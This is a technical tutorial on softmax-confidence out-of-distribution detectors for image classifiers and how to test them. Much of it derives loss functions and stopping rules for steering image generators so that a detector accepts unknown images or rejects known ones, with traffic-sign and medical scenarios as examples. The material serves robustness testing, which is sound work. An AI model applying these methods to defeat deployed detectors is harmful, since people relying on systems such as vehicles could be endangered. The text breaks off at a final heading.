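# Testing softmax-confidence detectors with generated images: unknown inputs accepted, known inputs rejected

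## What the detector does and what it means to fool it

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. Its developers train it on labelled examples, and it then assigns every image it receives to a class on the list, even if the image belongs to none of them. For example, a classifier with ten classes, including airplanes and cats, will label a cartoon face or a chest X-ray as one of the ten because it has no "none of these" option. Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to catch such images before anyone acts on the label. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are closely related, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) remark in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that people use the names interchangeably.

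The simplest detector uses only the classifier's own confidence and rejects an image if that confidence is low. Someone can test it by steering a generative image model until the detector accepts a generated picture of an unknown thing or rejects one of a known thing.

An input is known, or in-distribution, if it shows one of the classes the classifier learned in training, and unknown, or out-of-distribution, if it shows none of them. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) apply this definition strictly to ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They count an image as unknown only if no object from any class appears in it, even in the background. One of their examples is a photograph of a flying fox, a bat outside the 1,000 classes, with oranges behind it. Orange is a class, so the photograph is a known input, and a classifier that confidently labels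 it "orange" is correct.

### From class scores to a rejection

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class. These numbers are the logits; they can take any value, and a higher logit means more support for that class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With K classes and logits f₁, f₂ and so on, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

where the sum runs over all K classes. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, they add up to 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raise the first logit from 2 to 4 and its probability climbs to 0.94. The probabilities always sum to one, so the highest can never fall below 1/K (a third here, 0.1% with 1,000 classes), and it reaches that floor only when all logits are equal.

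The detector compares the highest of the K probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), with a threshold τ. If the MSP is at least τ, the detector accepts the image and keeps the classifier's label. Otherwise, it rejects the image.

This method goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They showed that the MSP is not a trustworthy probability, since a classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. But they claimed that images the classifier labels correctly tend to score higher than images it gets wrong and higher than unknown images, so the score can separate the groups even where its absolute value is misleading.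 For example, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, gave photographs of scenes from outside those classes an average MSP of 72%. That looks like confidence on its own, but the score is still useful for detection because most of the known test images scored higher.

They also tried a score based on all the probabilities, measuring their divergence from the uniform distribution (in which all classes are equally likely), and got results highly correlated with those of the MSP. They deliberately left out adversarial images, which are constructed to cause errors, and dealt with them in a separate paper. The rationale for the MSP therefore describes what tends to happen with images that nobody has optimised against it.

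The MSP is an old method, but it is hard to beat. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven detection methods on a large number of ImageNet classifiers and found that many of the methods did not consistently improve on it.

### Setting the threshold

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported how well the score separates the groups and left the threshold open. A user has to pick one. Suppose a developer has twenty known test images and five unknown ones, with these (invented) scores:

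| Images | MSP |
|---|---|
| Known (20) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.62, 0.41 |
| Unknown (5) | 0.92, 0.71, 0.55, 0.48, 0.33 |

No threshold perfectly separates the known images from the unknown ones. A threshold of 0.95 would reject all five unknown images but also twelve known ones, and a threshold of 0.40 would accept every known image along with four of the five unknown ones.

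The usual convention is to set the threshold so that 95% of the known test images pass. Here that means nineteen of the twenty, and the highest threshold that lets them through is 0.62. The detector then rejects the known image at 0.41 although nobody has tampered with it, perhaps because it is dark or the object is half hidden. The same rule rejects 500 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. A rejected known image is therefore evidence that the detector was fooled only if its unmodified version would have passed.

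At the threshold of 0.62, the detector accepts two of the five unknown images, those scoring 0.92 and 0.71. This share, 40%, is the FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. The field counts known images as the "positives", so an unknown image that passes is a false positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) used this measure, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still used it.

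The other standard measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. The list has 20 known and 5 unknown images, which make 100 such pairs. Ten known images score higher than the unknown image at 0.92, seventeen score higher than the one at 0.71, nineteen score higher than each of those at 0.55 and 0.48, and all twenty score higher than the one at 0.33. The known image therefore scores higher in 85 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1. For comparison, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against the scene photographs, and 0.85 for handwritten digits against printed characters.

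Real thresholds can be much lower than 0.62. For two ImageNet classifiers that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined, a ResNet-50 and a stronger Vision Transformer, the threshold under the 95% convention is an MSP of 38%. Someone building images to fool such a detector therefore needs to raise only one of the 1,000 classes to 38% to get an unknown image accepted, but has to keep all 1,000 below 38% to get a known image rejected.

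Both measures are also averages over the images somebody happened to collect. An FPR95 of 1% on ten thousand unknown photographs, though low, means that the detector accepted a hundred of them as known, and someone who can search for images only has to find more like them.

### The two errors and what they cost

This kind of detector can accept an unknown input as known (a false acceptance, written "OOD → ID" in the literature) or reject a known input as unknown (a false rejection, "ID → OOD").

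A car's traffic-sign classifier can only label images as signs. If the detector accepts a picture of a cat, the classifier will label it as a sign, such as a speed limit or a stop sign, and the car may brake. A more realistic attack uses objects already found beside roads. *DARTS* (2018) describes attacks that alter advertisements, logos or blank signs until the classifier labels them as a particular traffic sign. In *Fooling machine learning models*, Hu and Pang (2025) instead used generated cartoon faces that a CIFAR-10 classifier labels "airplane" with high confidence. They also attacked a classifier for German traffic signs.

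The harm from a false rejection depends on what the system does with the rejected image. Bitterwolf and colleagues list three options: call in a person, steer towards a safe state, or make no prediction. In a hospital, calling in a person does little harm, since a doctor looks at a scan that the software could have handled. In the car, making no prediction on a stop sign can be deadly, because the car drives as if the sign weren't there. A developer who worries only about accepting unknown inputs will tend to raise the threshold, and every increase makes false rejections more frequent.

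The classifier can also mislabel a known input that the detector correctly accepts, for example by classifying a real stop sign as a speed limit sign. Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped that a low MSP would reveal these errors too, but a test of false acceptance and false rejection should count them separately.

### Images made to order

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that improve by competing with each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, called the latent z, into an image x = G(z). The discriminator tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. After training, only the generator is used. Different latents give different images, so someone who wants a face with a particular property can search for a z that produces it.

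A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion generates a picture from a written description, the prompt. It starts from random noise, called the latent, and removes the noise in a series of steps guided by the prompt. Software first splits a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat" into tokens, roughly one per word, and looks up a vector for each, the token embedding. Another network, the text encoder, then combines the token embeddings into a single text embedding. The image is x = G(z; e_text), where G is the diffusion model, z is the latent and e_text is the text embedding. Because a token embedding is a row of numbers, one can shift the embedding for "cat" slightly, to a position that matches no word, and still get a picture of a different cat. *SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searches for images this way and reports changes in colour, background, viewing angle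 and style.

Most research on fooling classifiers has used another technique, pixel perturbation, in which the attacker changes the pixels of a real photograph by amounts too small for people to notice. The altered picture still shows what the original showed, so nobody has to judge its content. A generated image has no original, and its pixels can take any values, so people have to look at it and decide what it shows. But generated images can differ from each other in the ways that photographs do, and a failure on them is some evidence about how the detector would handle inputs that might turn up without an attacker.

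This is the thought behind the natural adversarial example, a realistic image on which the classifier and a human observer disagree. Lin and colleagues write the set of such images for a classifier F as

A = {x ∈ S : O(x) ≠ F(x)}

where S contains all images that arise naturally in the world and look realistic to people, and O(x) is the true category of x, which in practice means a human judgement. A generated image can only approximate membership of S, as it did not arise in the world at all. *VENOM* (2025) places natural adversarial examples within the larger group of unrestricted adversarial examples, which also includes artificially perturbed images.

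This definition needs adjusting for a detector. The true category of an unknown image is never on the classifier's list, so O(x) and F(x) differ for every unknown image, and no search is needed to find one. Hu and Pang make the same observation, so they count an attack on an unprotected classifier as successful only if it produces a class chosen in advance. An image fools a detector if the detector accepts it when people say it shows none of the classes, or rejects it when people say it shows one of them.

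### Where the two-directional test comes from

Published evaluations rarely test detectors on images like these. Almost all the work Hu and Pang reviewed tested detectors on unknown images collected from the real world, and the exception they name used pixel perturbations.

The proposal to generate images against the detector in both directions comes from a single paragraph of *SD-NAE*. The paragraph is headed "Possible Extension" in the first version, from November 2023, and appears in an appendix under "Other application scenarios" in the 2024 version, a short paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. Lin and colleagues point out that detectors often threshold the MSP, so their search for images can be turned on the detector by changing only the loss, the quantity that the search minimises. One loss raises the classifier's confidence on an unknown image, and another lowers it on a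 known one. They did not try either loss. Their experiments concern ordinary misclassification, in which a known object receives the wrong known label. Hu and Pang carried out the false-acceptance half of the idea with cartoon faces, using a GAN instead of Stable Diffusion.

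## Why high confidence does not show that an input is familiar

The MSP measures how far one known class is ahead of the other known classes. This is easier to see after dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(fₖ):

pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(fⱼ − fₖ))

The sum now runs over every class j except k and contains only differences between logits, so adding a constant to every logit does not change the MSP. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give an MSP of 0.67, as do 12, 11 and 10, and −8, −9 and −10. If a high logit means strong support for a class, an image with hardly any support for any of the three classes can get the same MSP as an image with strong support for all three.

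Training does not correct this. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it also stays the same when all the logits change by the same amount.

Without a "none of these" option, softmax probabilities also cannot indicate that every class fits poorly. *SLOVA* (Wójcik, Grela and colleagues, 2022) contrasts softmax with a one-vs-all classifier, which computes a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, 1 / (1 + exp(−fₖ)). For the logits −8, −9 and −10, all three probabilities are below 0.04%, so the classifier can reject the image. Under softmax, an MSP of 0.99 for a picture of a cat means only that one traffic sign fits the picture much better than the other signs.

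### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the logits of ReLU networks, a very common type, spread apart when the input is extreme enough. These networks therefore can't be relied on to keep their logits close together on strange inputs, which could have kept them safe in practice.

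A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with a simple switch, the rectified linear unit, which lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many units and so finitely many on/off patterns, which divide the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within one region, the logit of class k is

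fₖ(x) = ⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ

where the vector vₖ and the number aₖ are fixed for that region.

The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, and the gap between the logit of the class with the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩ and every other logit grows linearly with α. The exponentials in the formula for that class's pₖ therefore shrink to zero, and the MSP approaches 1. For example, if the three logits in the last region are 0.3α + 1, 0.1α + 2 and 0, the MSP is 0.72 at α = 10, 0.95 at α = 20 and 0.9999 at α = 50.

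The theorem assumes that no two classes share a vector v within a region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. The result holds for almost every direction, except those where two classes tie for the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩. It covers convolutional and residual networks, the standard designs for images at the time, but not Vision Transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common fix for overconfidence, doesn't help because the same confidence appears further out.

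The larger limitation is that pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up forever and the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tried the construction anyway on four networks. They multiplied random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits. Then they clipped the pixel values to the valid range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%. But these images are strange, because at a factor of 8.1, roughly seven in eight pixel values end up at the maximum.

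Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, object that scaling is a misleading model of unfamiliarity. In a two-dimensional plot, scaling up a training point is the most obvious way to make an outlier. But multiplying the pixel values of a handwritten 7 makes a brighter 7, and it's doubtful that a detector should reject it. The objection seems right, so the theorem can't settle how the detector treats pictures of unknown things, and experiments on valid images are needed.

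### Unrecognisable images with near-certain labels

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes the classic experiment. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps, for each class, the image that the classifier has given the highest confidence so far. One version changed pixels individually and produced images resembling television static. The other evolved small networks that compute a colour from each pixel's position, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition.

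On a classifier of handwritten digits, the patterns and the static both reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, though the images look nothing like digits. On AlexNet, an early classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the median was lower, at 88.11% for the patterns and 21.59% for the static. Even so, the static passed 99% for 45 of the classes.

The patterns suggest what went wrong. The one that AlexNet labels "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a class given the image, which requires only the features that tell the classes apart. It does not learn p(x), how likely such an image is, so stitching can be enough for a confident "baseball" label even when the image contains no ball.

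High-confidence images were harder to generate for the dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that ImageNet has many of these classes, so an image must score high for one breed and low for all the similar ones before softmax yields a high probability. The other is that the network was trained on more pictures of dogs and cats and was less overfitted to them.

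In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated these experiments on AlexNet and two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16. They also added a much simpler search, itself called SPOOF, which starts from a black image. At each step, the search picks a random pixel and one of its three colour channels, tries a random value, and keeps the change only if the classifier's confidence in a chosen class goes up. It uses only the classifier's output probabilities, not its gradients. Gupta and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries for each of the 1,000 classes, and about 1% to 4% of the pixels in the finished images were not black.

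| Classifier | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Median after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 99.99% |

The gap between median and mean for the two convolutional networks shows that the search did much worse on a minority of classes. ViT-B/16 had no such gap, and its median reached 95% after 13,700 queries. So the most modern of the three was the easiest to fool, even though the ReLU theorem doesn't apply to it.

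Gupta and colleagues measured confidence without applying a rejection threshold, but the medians are far above the 38% threshold that Bitterwolf and colleagues found for two similar classifiers. A detector with a threshold near 38% would accept more than half of these nearly black images as known.

The repeat experiments also showed that the low 2014 result for static on AlexNet reflected a search that stopped early. With about 8,000 queries per class, similar to the original budget, the static's median confidence was again low, at 25.89%. With 50,000 queries, it reached 99.91%. A detector that appears to survive an attack may likewise have faced a search that stopped too early.

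One defence is to add a class for inputs that belong to none of the known classes, and retrain the network with fooling images as its examples. Nguyen and colleagues did this for fifteen rounds on the digit classifier, and the evolutionary search still found new fooling images every time. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence for the patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect that patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

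Gupta and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with a 1,001st class (last column of the table). The result is weaker evidence against retraining than it looks, because they retrained only the final layer, leaving the features underneath unchanged, and tripled the search to 150,000 queries per class. The defence also worked against static on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. SPOOF still succeeded against all three classifiers, so the extra class seems to help against some kinds of image and not others.

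### Why the score works on ordinary images

None of this explains why the MSP separates known from unknown photographs as well as it does. Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five small image collections in turn, with the other four as unknowns, and measured an average AUROC of 0.88. The scores ranged from 0.79 for CIFAR-100 to 0.96 for handwritten digits. Classifiers trained first on ImageNet and then on a specialised collection, such as flowers or satellite images, averaged 0.99.

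Their explanation is that a deep network works as a filter. Its last hidden layer produces a list of activations, z, that respond to the features useful for telling the known classes apart. The logit of class i is the product of z with a weight vector for that class:

fᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖z‖ cos θᵢ

Here ‖z‖ is the overall strength of the activations, and θᵢ is the angle between z and the weights for class i. This angle is small when the features occur in the combination typical of that class. An unrelated photograph rarely contains these features, so ‖z‖ tends to be small. When it does contain some, they tend to appear in unusual combinations, so no angle is very small.

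Weak activations shrink the differences between logits as well as their level, and smaller differences lower the softmax confidence. If an image with logits 4, 2 and 0 had activations half as strong, the logits would be 2, 1 and 0, and the MSP would drop from 0.87 to 0.67. To check this idea, Pearce and colleagues gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence all had digit-like features.

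In the same study, Pearce and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors in the five small collections to feature overlap, where a known and an unknown image produce the same activations in the last hidden layer. No score computed from that layer alone can separate the two images. Unrelated photographs overlap by accident, but a search that maximises confidence can be used to create the overlap deliberately, which may explain why a search can defeat the filter. The baseball pattern looks like an example. Pearce and colleagues limit their own claims to unknown images that nobody has optimised.

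### What a benchmark average leaves out

The MSP is now a reasonable baseline for ordinary unknown images, but some other scores do better. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares it with nine other established scores on five sets of unknown images for ImageNet. The MSP averages an AUROC of 0.82 and accepts 57% of the unknown images at the usual threshold. Using the highest logit instead of the highest probability lowers the share accepted to 50%, and ReAct, which first caps unusually large activations, lowers it to 42%. A score based on distance from the training data does worse than the MSP, accepting 72%.

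The advantage of the newer scores over the MSP depends on the test set. On SSB-hard, whose unknown classes closely resemble known ones, the MSP accepts 74% of the images, and only one of the other nine scores accepts fewer, by less than a percentage point. *RankOOD* (2025) reports averages over three smaller collections of known images. On these, the MSP accepts 42% of unknown images, and ODIN, a 2017 refinement of the MSP, accepts 50%.

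Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 unknown images from ImageNet that people had mislabelled as known classes. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, labelled as an electric ray. They then tested 21 scores, including the MSP, on a strong modern classifier and reported the best result for each test set. The lowest acceptance rate was 1.2% for a set of plant photographs and 65.0% for the mislabelled images. The MSP must therefore have accepted at least 65% of the mislabelled images, even though nobody had optimised them against any detector.

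A bigger test set would not solve the problem. It would give a more precise estimate of how often the detector accepts unknown images from the same source, but Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that 655 images already estimate that rate to within 3.9 percentage points. An attacker doesn't draw images from that source, but searches for one the detector will accept. Whether the search can succeed depends on the highest score any unknown image can reach, which an average does not limit.

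Hein and colleagues tested how well confidence separates known images from unknown ones on a CIFAR-10 classifier. With random noise as the unknown images, confidence gave an AUROC of 0.83, about the same as for photographs of house numbers. They then searched for changes to the noise that would raise the confidence, altering each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The images still looked like noise, but the AUROC fell to 0.035, so the noise nearly always scored higher than a real photograph from the known classes. A second classifier, trained to be unconfident on noise, had an AUROC of 1.000 before the search and 0.032 after it. At the usual threshold, it accepted none of the original noise images but 98% of the altered ones.

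## Writing the loss for each direction

A search through a generator changes the latent or a token embedding in small steps, and the classifier scores the image after each step. The loss turns these scores into one number that falls as the image gets closer to fooling the detector. A tester with access to the classifier's internals can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, then apply the chain rule back through the classifier and the generator to find the direction of the next step.

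### Raising one class to the threshold

For false acceptance, Lin and colleagues propose the cross-entropy against a single chosen class t. Cross-entropy compares the classifier's probabilities pₖ with a list of target probabilities yₖ through the sum −Σₖ yₖ ln pₖ. Here the target list is one-hot, meaning that yₜ is 1 and every other yₖ is 0, so only one term remains:

L = −ln pₜ = ln Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) − fₜ

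The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − yₖ. In the earlier example, with logits 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, making the third class the target gives a loss of 2.41 and a gradient of 0.67, 0.24 and −0.91. A step against the gradient raises the third logit and lowers the other two. The gradient on the target logit has size 1 − pₜ, so it is largest when the target's probability is near 0 and approaches 0 only as that probability approaches 1.

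The MSP can't be lower than pₜ, so the detector accepts the image once pₜ reaches the threshold τ. In terms of the loss, this means

L ≤ −ln τ

which is 0.105 for a threshold of 0.9 and 0.97 for the ImageNet threshold of 0.38. If the search adds a penalty to preserve the content of the image, as Lin and colleagues do, the bound applies to the cross-entropy term alone. The detector can also accept an image while L is still high, because another class has crossed the threshold on the way. A search aimed at "ship" that passes through a 0.93 for "airplane" has already found a false acceptance.

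### Choosing the target class

Any class can be the target, since the detector uses only the highest probability. The starting losses for two classes differ by exactly the difference between their logits, so in the example the loss is 0.41 for the first class, 1.41 for the second and 2.41 for the third. The class that is already most likely starts nearest to the threshold, so it is the obvious first choice.

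Some classes are harder to reach because a generator can change some image features more easily than others. Hu and Pang used cartoon faces to run ten gradient-free searches for each class of an undefended traffic-sign classifier. They reached the easiest sign in all ten searches and the hardest in only one. A tester whose search stalls should try other classes before concluding that the detector stopped it.

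Targeting the nearest class can also turn the image into a real example of that class. Suppose the prompt asks for a fox, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, and the classifier's top guess is "dog". Raising the confidence in "dog" may gradually turn the fox into a dog, and accepting the image would then be correct. If the target is "airplane" instead, the search starts from a lower confidence but is less likely to produce a real airplane.

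Sometimes the tester needs the accepted image to get a particular label, such as "stop sign". *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), a study that searched a GAN's inputs, describes forcing a specific class as harder than just changing the prediction. Even for classifiers with a detector, Hu and Pang counted a success only if the image passed the detector and received the class chosen in advance. Their success rates can therefore understate how often the detector accepted an unknown image.

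### Holding every class below the threshold

For false rejection, Lin and colleagues propose the cross-entropy against the uniform distribution, in which every target probability is 1/K:

U = −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ = ln Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) − (1/K) Σₖ fₖ

This uniform loss is the average of the K one-hot losses, and its gradient with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1/K. A step against this gradient lowers the logits of classes with probability above 1/K and raises the logits of those below it. In the three-class example, U is 1.41 and the gradient is (0.33, −0.09, −0.24). Developers also use this loss to train classifiers to have low confidence on examples of unknown inputs.

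The uniform loss splits into a constant and a measure of distance:

U = ln K + KL(u‖p)

Here u is the uniform distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. U is therefore at least ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. A uniform loss of 7 is close to the minimum for an ImageNet classifier but far above it for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

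To find out when a low U guarantees rejection, start from the opposite case and ask how small U can be if the MSP equals some value m. The top class contributes −ln m to the sum. The other K − 1 classes share the remaining probability 1 − m, and since the logarithm is concave, the sum of their −ln pₖ is smallest when they share it equally. The smallest possible loss is therefore

Uₘᵢₙ(m) = −(1/K) [ln m + (K − 1) ln((1 − m)/(K − 1))]

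The derivative of Uₘᵢₙ with respect to m is (Km − 1) / (Km(1 − m)), which is positive whenever m is above 1/K. So Uₘᵢₙ rises with the MSP, and every image the detector accepts has a uniform loss of at least Uₘᵢₙ(τ). If the search gets U below that value, the detector must reject the image.

### An example with ten classes

Let K be 10 and the threshold 0.9. For a false acceptance, the one-hot loss has to fall to 0.105. For a false rejection, the formula gives

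Uₘᵢₙ(0.9) = (0.105 + 9 × 4.500) / 10 = 4.06

because each of the other nine classes has a probability of 0.1/9, and −ln(0.1/9) is 4.500. Any image with a uniform loss below 4.06 is sure to be rejected.

The converse does not hold. Suppose the classifier gives two classes a probability of 0.49 each and the other eight 0.0025 each. The MSP is 0.49, so the detector rejects the image by a wide margin. But its uniform loss is

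U = (2 × 0.713 + 8 × 5.991) / 10 = 4.94

because the eight tiny probabilities have large negative logarithms. The condition is thus sufficient but not necessary. The uniform loss even ranks some images in the wrong order, since an image with one class at 0.9 and the rest equal has a loss of 4.06 and passes the detector. A tester who waited for U to drop below 4.06 would go on altering an image that the detector already rejects, and each unnecessary step could damage the content that makes it a known input.

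The uniform loss is much stricter than rejection requires. With 1,000 classes and a threshold of 0.38, rejection is guaranteed only when the loss is below 7.38, just 0.47 above its minimum. But the detector would also reject an image if three classes each had a third of the probability and the other 997 had none.

### One class has to win, or all have to stay low

The detector accepts an image if at least one of the K class probabilities reaches the threshold, and rejects it only if all K stay below. A search for false acceptances can therefore raise the probability of any one class and ignore how the rest is divided. In a search for false rejections, lowering one class is not enough, because the probability it loses moves to the other classes. For example, pushing "cat" down from 0.97 may just push "dog" up to 0.95.

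The number of classes that must share the probability depends on the threshold. An MSP below 0.9 requires at least two classes, and one below 0.38 requires at least three. Splitting the probability almost evenly between "cat" and "dog" therefore makes the detector wrongly reject a known input at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.38.

This doesn't settle which direction is harder in practice. Classifiers don't produce all lists of probabilities equally often, so the rarity of confident lists doesn't show that false acceptance is nearly impossible. If lists of ten probabilities were drawn uniformly, only about one in a hundred million would contain a class at 0.9 or above. But training rewards near-certainty on known images, and a search for false rejections has to undo that certainty while the image still shows the class.

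### Other losses and their gradients

Directly maximising or minimising the MSP, which the detector thresholds, can give very small gradients. The derivative of the highest probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is close to 0 or 1. A search for false rejections usually starts with a confidently classified known image, so the gradient is smallest at the start. Using ln p instead does not help, since its derivative, 1 − p, is also tiny when p is close to 1. The logarithm does help in a search for false acceptances. At a starting probability of 0.001, maximising pₜ gives a gradient of about 0.001, whereas the one-hot loss gives one of 0.999.

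Another possible loss is the entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, which is low when the probability is concentrated and highest when it is uniform. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) perturbed the pixels of photographs in both directions, minimising the entropy for unknown images and the uniform loss for known ones. Minimising the entropy does not require choosing a target class. A low enough entropy also guarantees acceptance. Entropy is an average of the values −ln pₖ, the smallest of which is −ln(MSP), so if it falls to −ln τ, the MSP is at least τ and the detector accepts the image.

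Maximising the entropy of known images would rank the two examples above correctly, because the rejected image has an entropy of 0.82 and the accepted one 0.54. Its weakness is again the gradient. The table gives the size of the gradient on the highest logit for ten classes, when the other nine classes are equally likely. The last row is the log-odds of the top class, ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Quantity to change for a false rejection | MSP 0.50 | MSP 0.99 | MSP 0.9999 |
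|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| Logarithm of the highest probability | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Entropy | 0.55 | 0.067 | 0.0011 |
| Uniform loss | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Log-odds of the top class | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some search methods rescale the gradient or use only its sign, so they can still work when the gradient is very small, but not when the computer rounds it to zero. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) documents this for ordinary misclassification. On two small CIFAR-10 classifiers, the search succeeded on every image when the loss was computed from the logits. When the loss was computed after the softmax, the images it failed on were those whose cross-entropy was zero.

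*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) uses one formula for both directions. Its pseudo-code lowers the uniform loss for known images and raises it for unknown ones. The paper describes raising the loss as minimising the entropy, but the two are not equivalent. If two of ten classes have probabilities near 0.5 and the other eight have probabilities near one in a billion, the uniform loss is about 16.7, but a detector with a threshold of 0.9 still rejects the image. With more than two classes and a threshold above one half, even an arbitrarily high uniform loss does not guarantee acceptance. Minimising the one-hot loss or the entropy is a safer way to get unknown images accepted.

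### Margins measured in logits

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses for perturbing pixels, and cross-entropy came last. Image quality differed by a factor of three between the best loss and the worst. Their ranking may not apply to a search through a generator, because they were looking for the smallest change to a photograph, which such a search doesn't need. Hu and Pang tried several losses on generated images and found that none was best against every defence.

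The default loss in Carlini and Wagner's method compares the target class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes. It stops falling once the target leads by a chosen margin κ. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that with a margin of zero, any slight further change to the image may reverse the result.

For a detector, a lead over the runner-up is not quite the right quantity, since the MSP also depends on the other classes. With ten classes and a lead of 3, the MSP can be anywhere from 0.69, if the other nine are tied, to 0.95, if the runner-up is the only serious rival. The lead alone decides the outcome only when it is large or small enough. The detector is sure to accept if the top logit leads the runner-up by at least

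G = ln((K − 1) τ / (1 − τ))

and sure to reject if the lead is below c = ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For ten classes and a threshold of 0.9, G is 4.39 and c is 2.20. A lead of 3 lies between them, so the other classes decide. A loss that simply raises one logit, or lowers all of them, can fail altogether, because the other logits may move by the same amount and leave the MSP unchanged.

The log-odds avoid the uncertainty. They can be written in terms of the logits as

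sₜ = fₜ − ln Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

where the sum leaves out class t. The detector accepts exactly when the log-odds of the top class reach c. A loss that stops at the threshold is therefore

- for false acceptance, the larger of 0 and c + κ − sₜ
- for false rejection, the larger of 0 and s − c + κ, where s belongs to whichever class is currently on top.

With a positive κ, either loss reaches zero only after the image has crossed the threshold by a margin set by κ. If κ is 0.5, an image meant to be falsely accepted must reach an MSP of 0.937, and one meant to be falsely rejected must fall to 0.845. Until then, the gradient on the class in question has magnitude 1.

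The false-rejection loss can stall when the threshold is below one half. A step that lowers the top class raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so nearly all the increase goes to the runner-up. Once two classes are tied near 0.5, the search may do little more than swap their order, but getting below a threshold of 0.38 requires raising a third class as well. Minimising the MSP directly causes the same problem. The uniform loss pushes all classes with negligible probability upward almost equally, so the search can continue past the tie. This makes it the better default for ImageNet-sized detectors, although its value is a poor guide to when the search has succeeded.

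### When to stop

It is sensible to use the loss to set the direction of each step and the detector's own rule to determine when to stop. After every step, the tester computes the image's MSP and compares it with the threshold, plus or minus a small margin. Hu and Pang's procedure for undefended classifiers stops as soon as the chosen class has the highest probability. That is not enough here, because with ten classes the highest probability can be only 0.2, and a detector with a threshold of 0.9 would reject the image.

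The margin matters because saving the image to a file or resizing it can shift the score slightly. The tester should base the final decision on the image in the form the detector will receive.

### Why a misclassification loss can miss both goals

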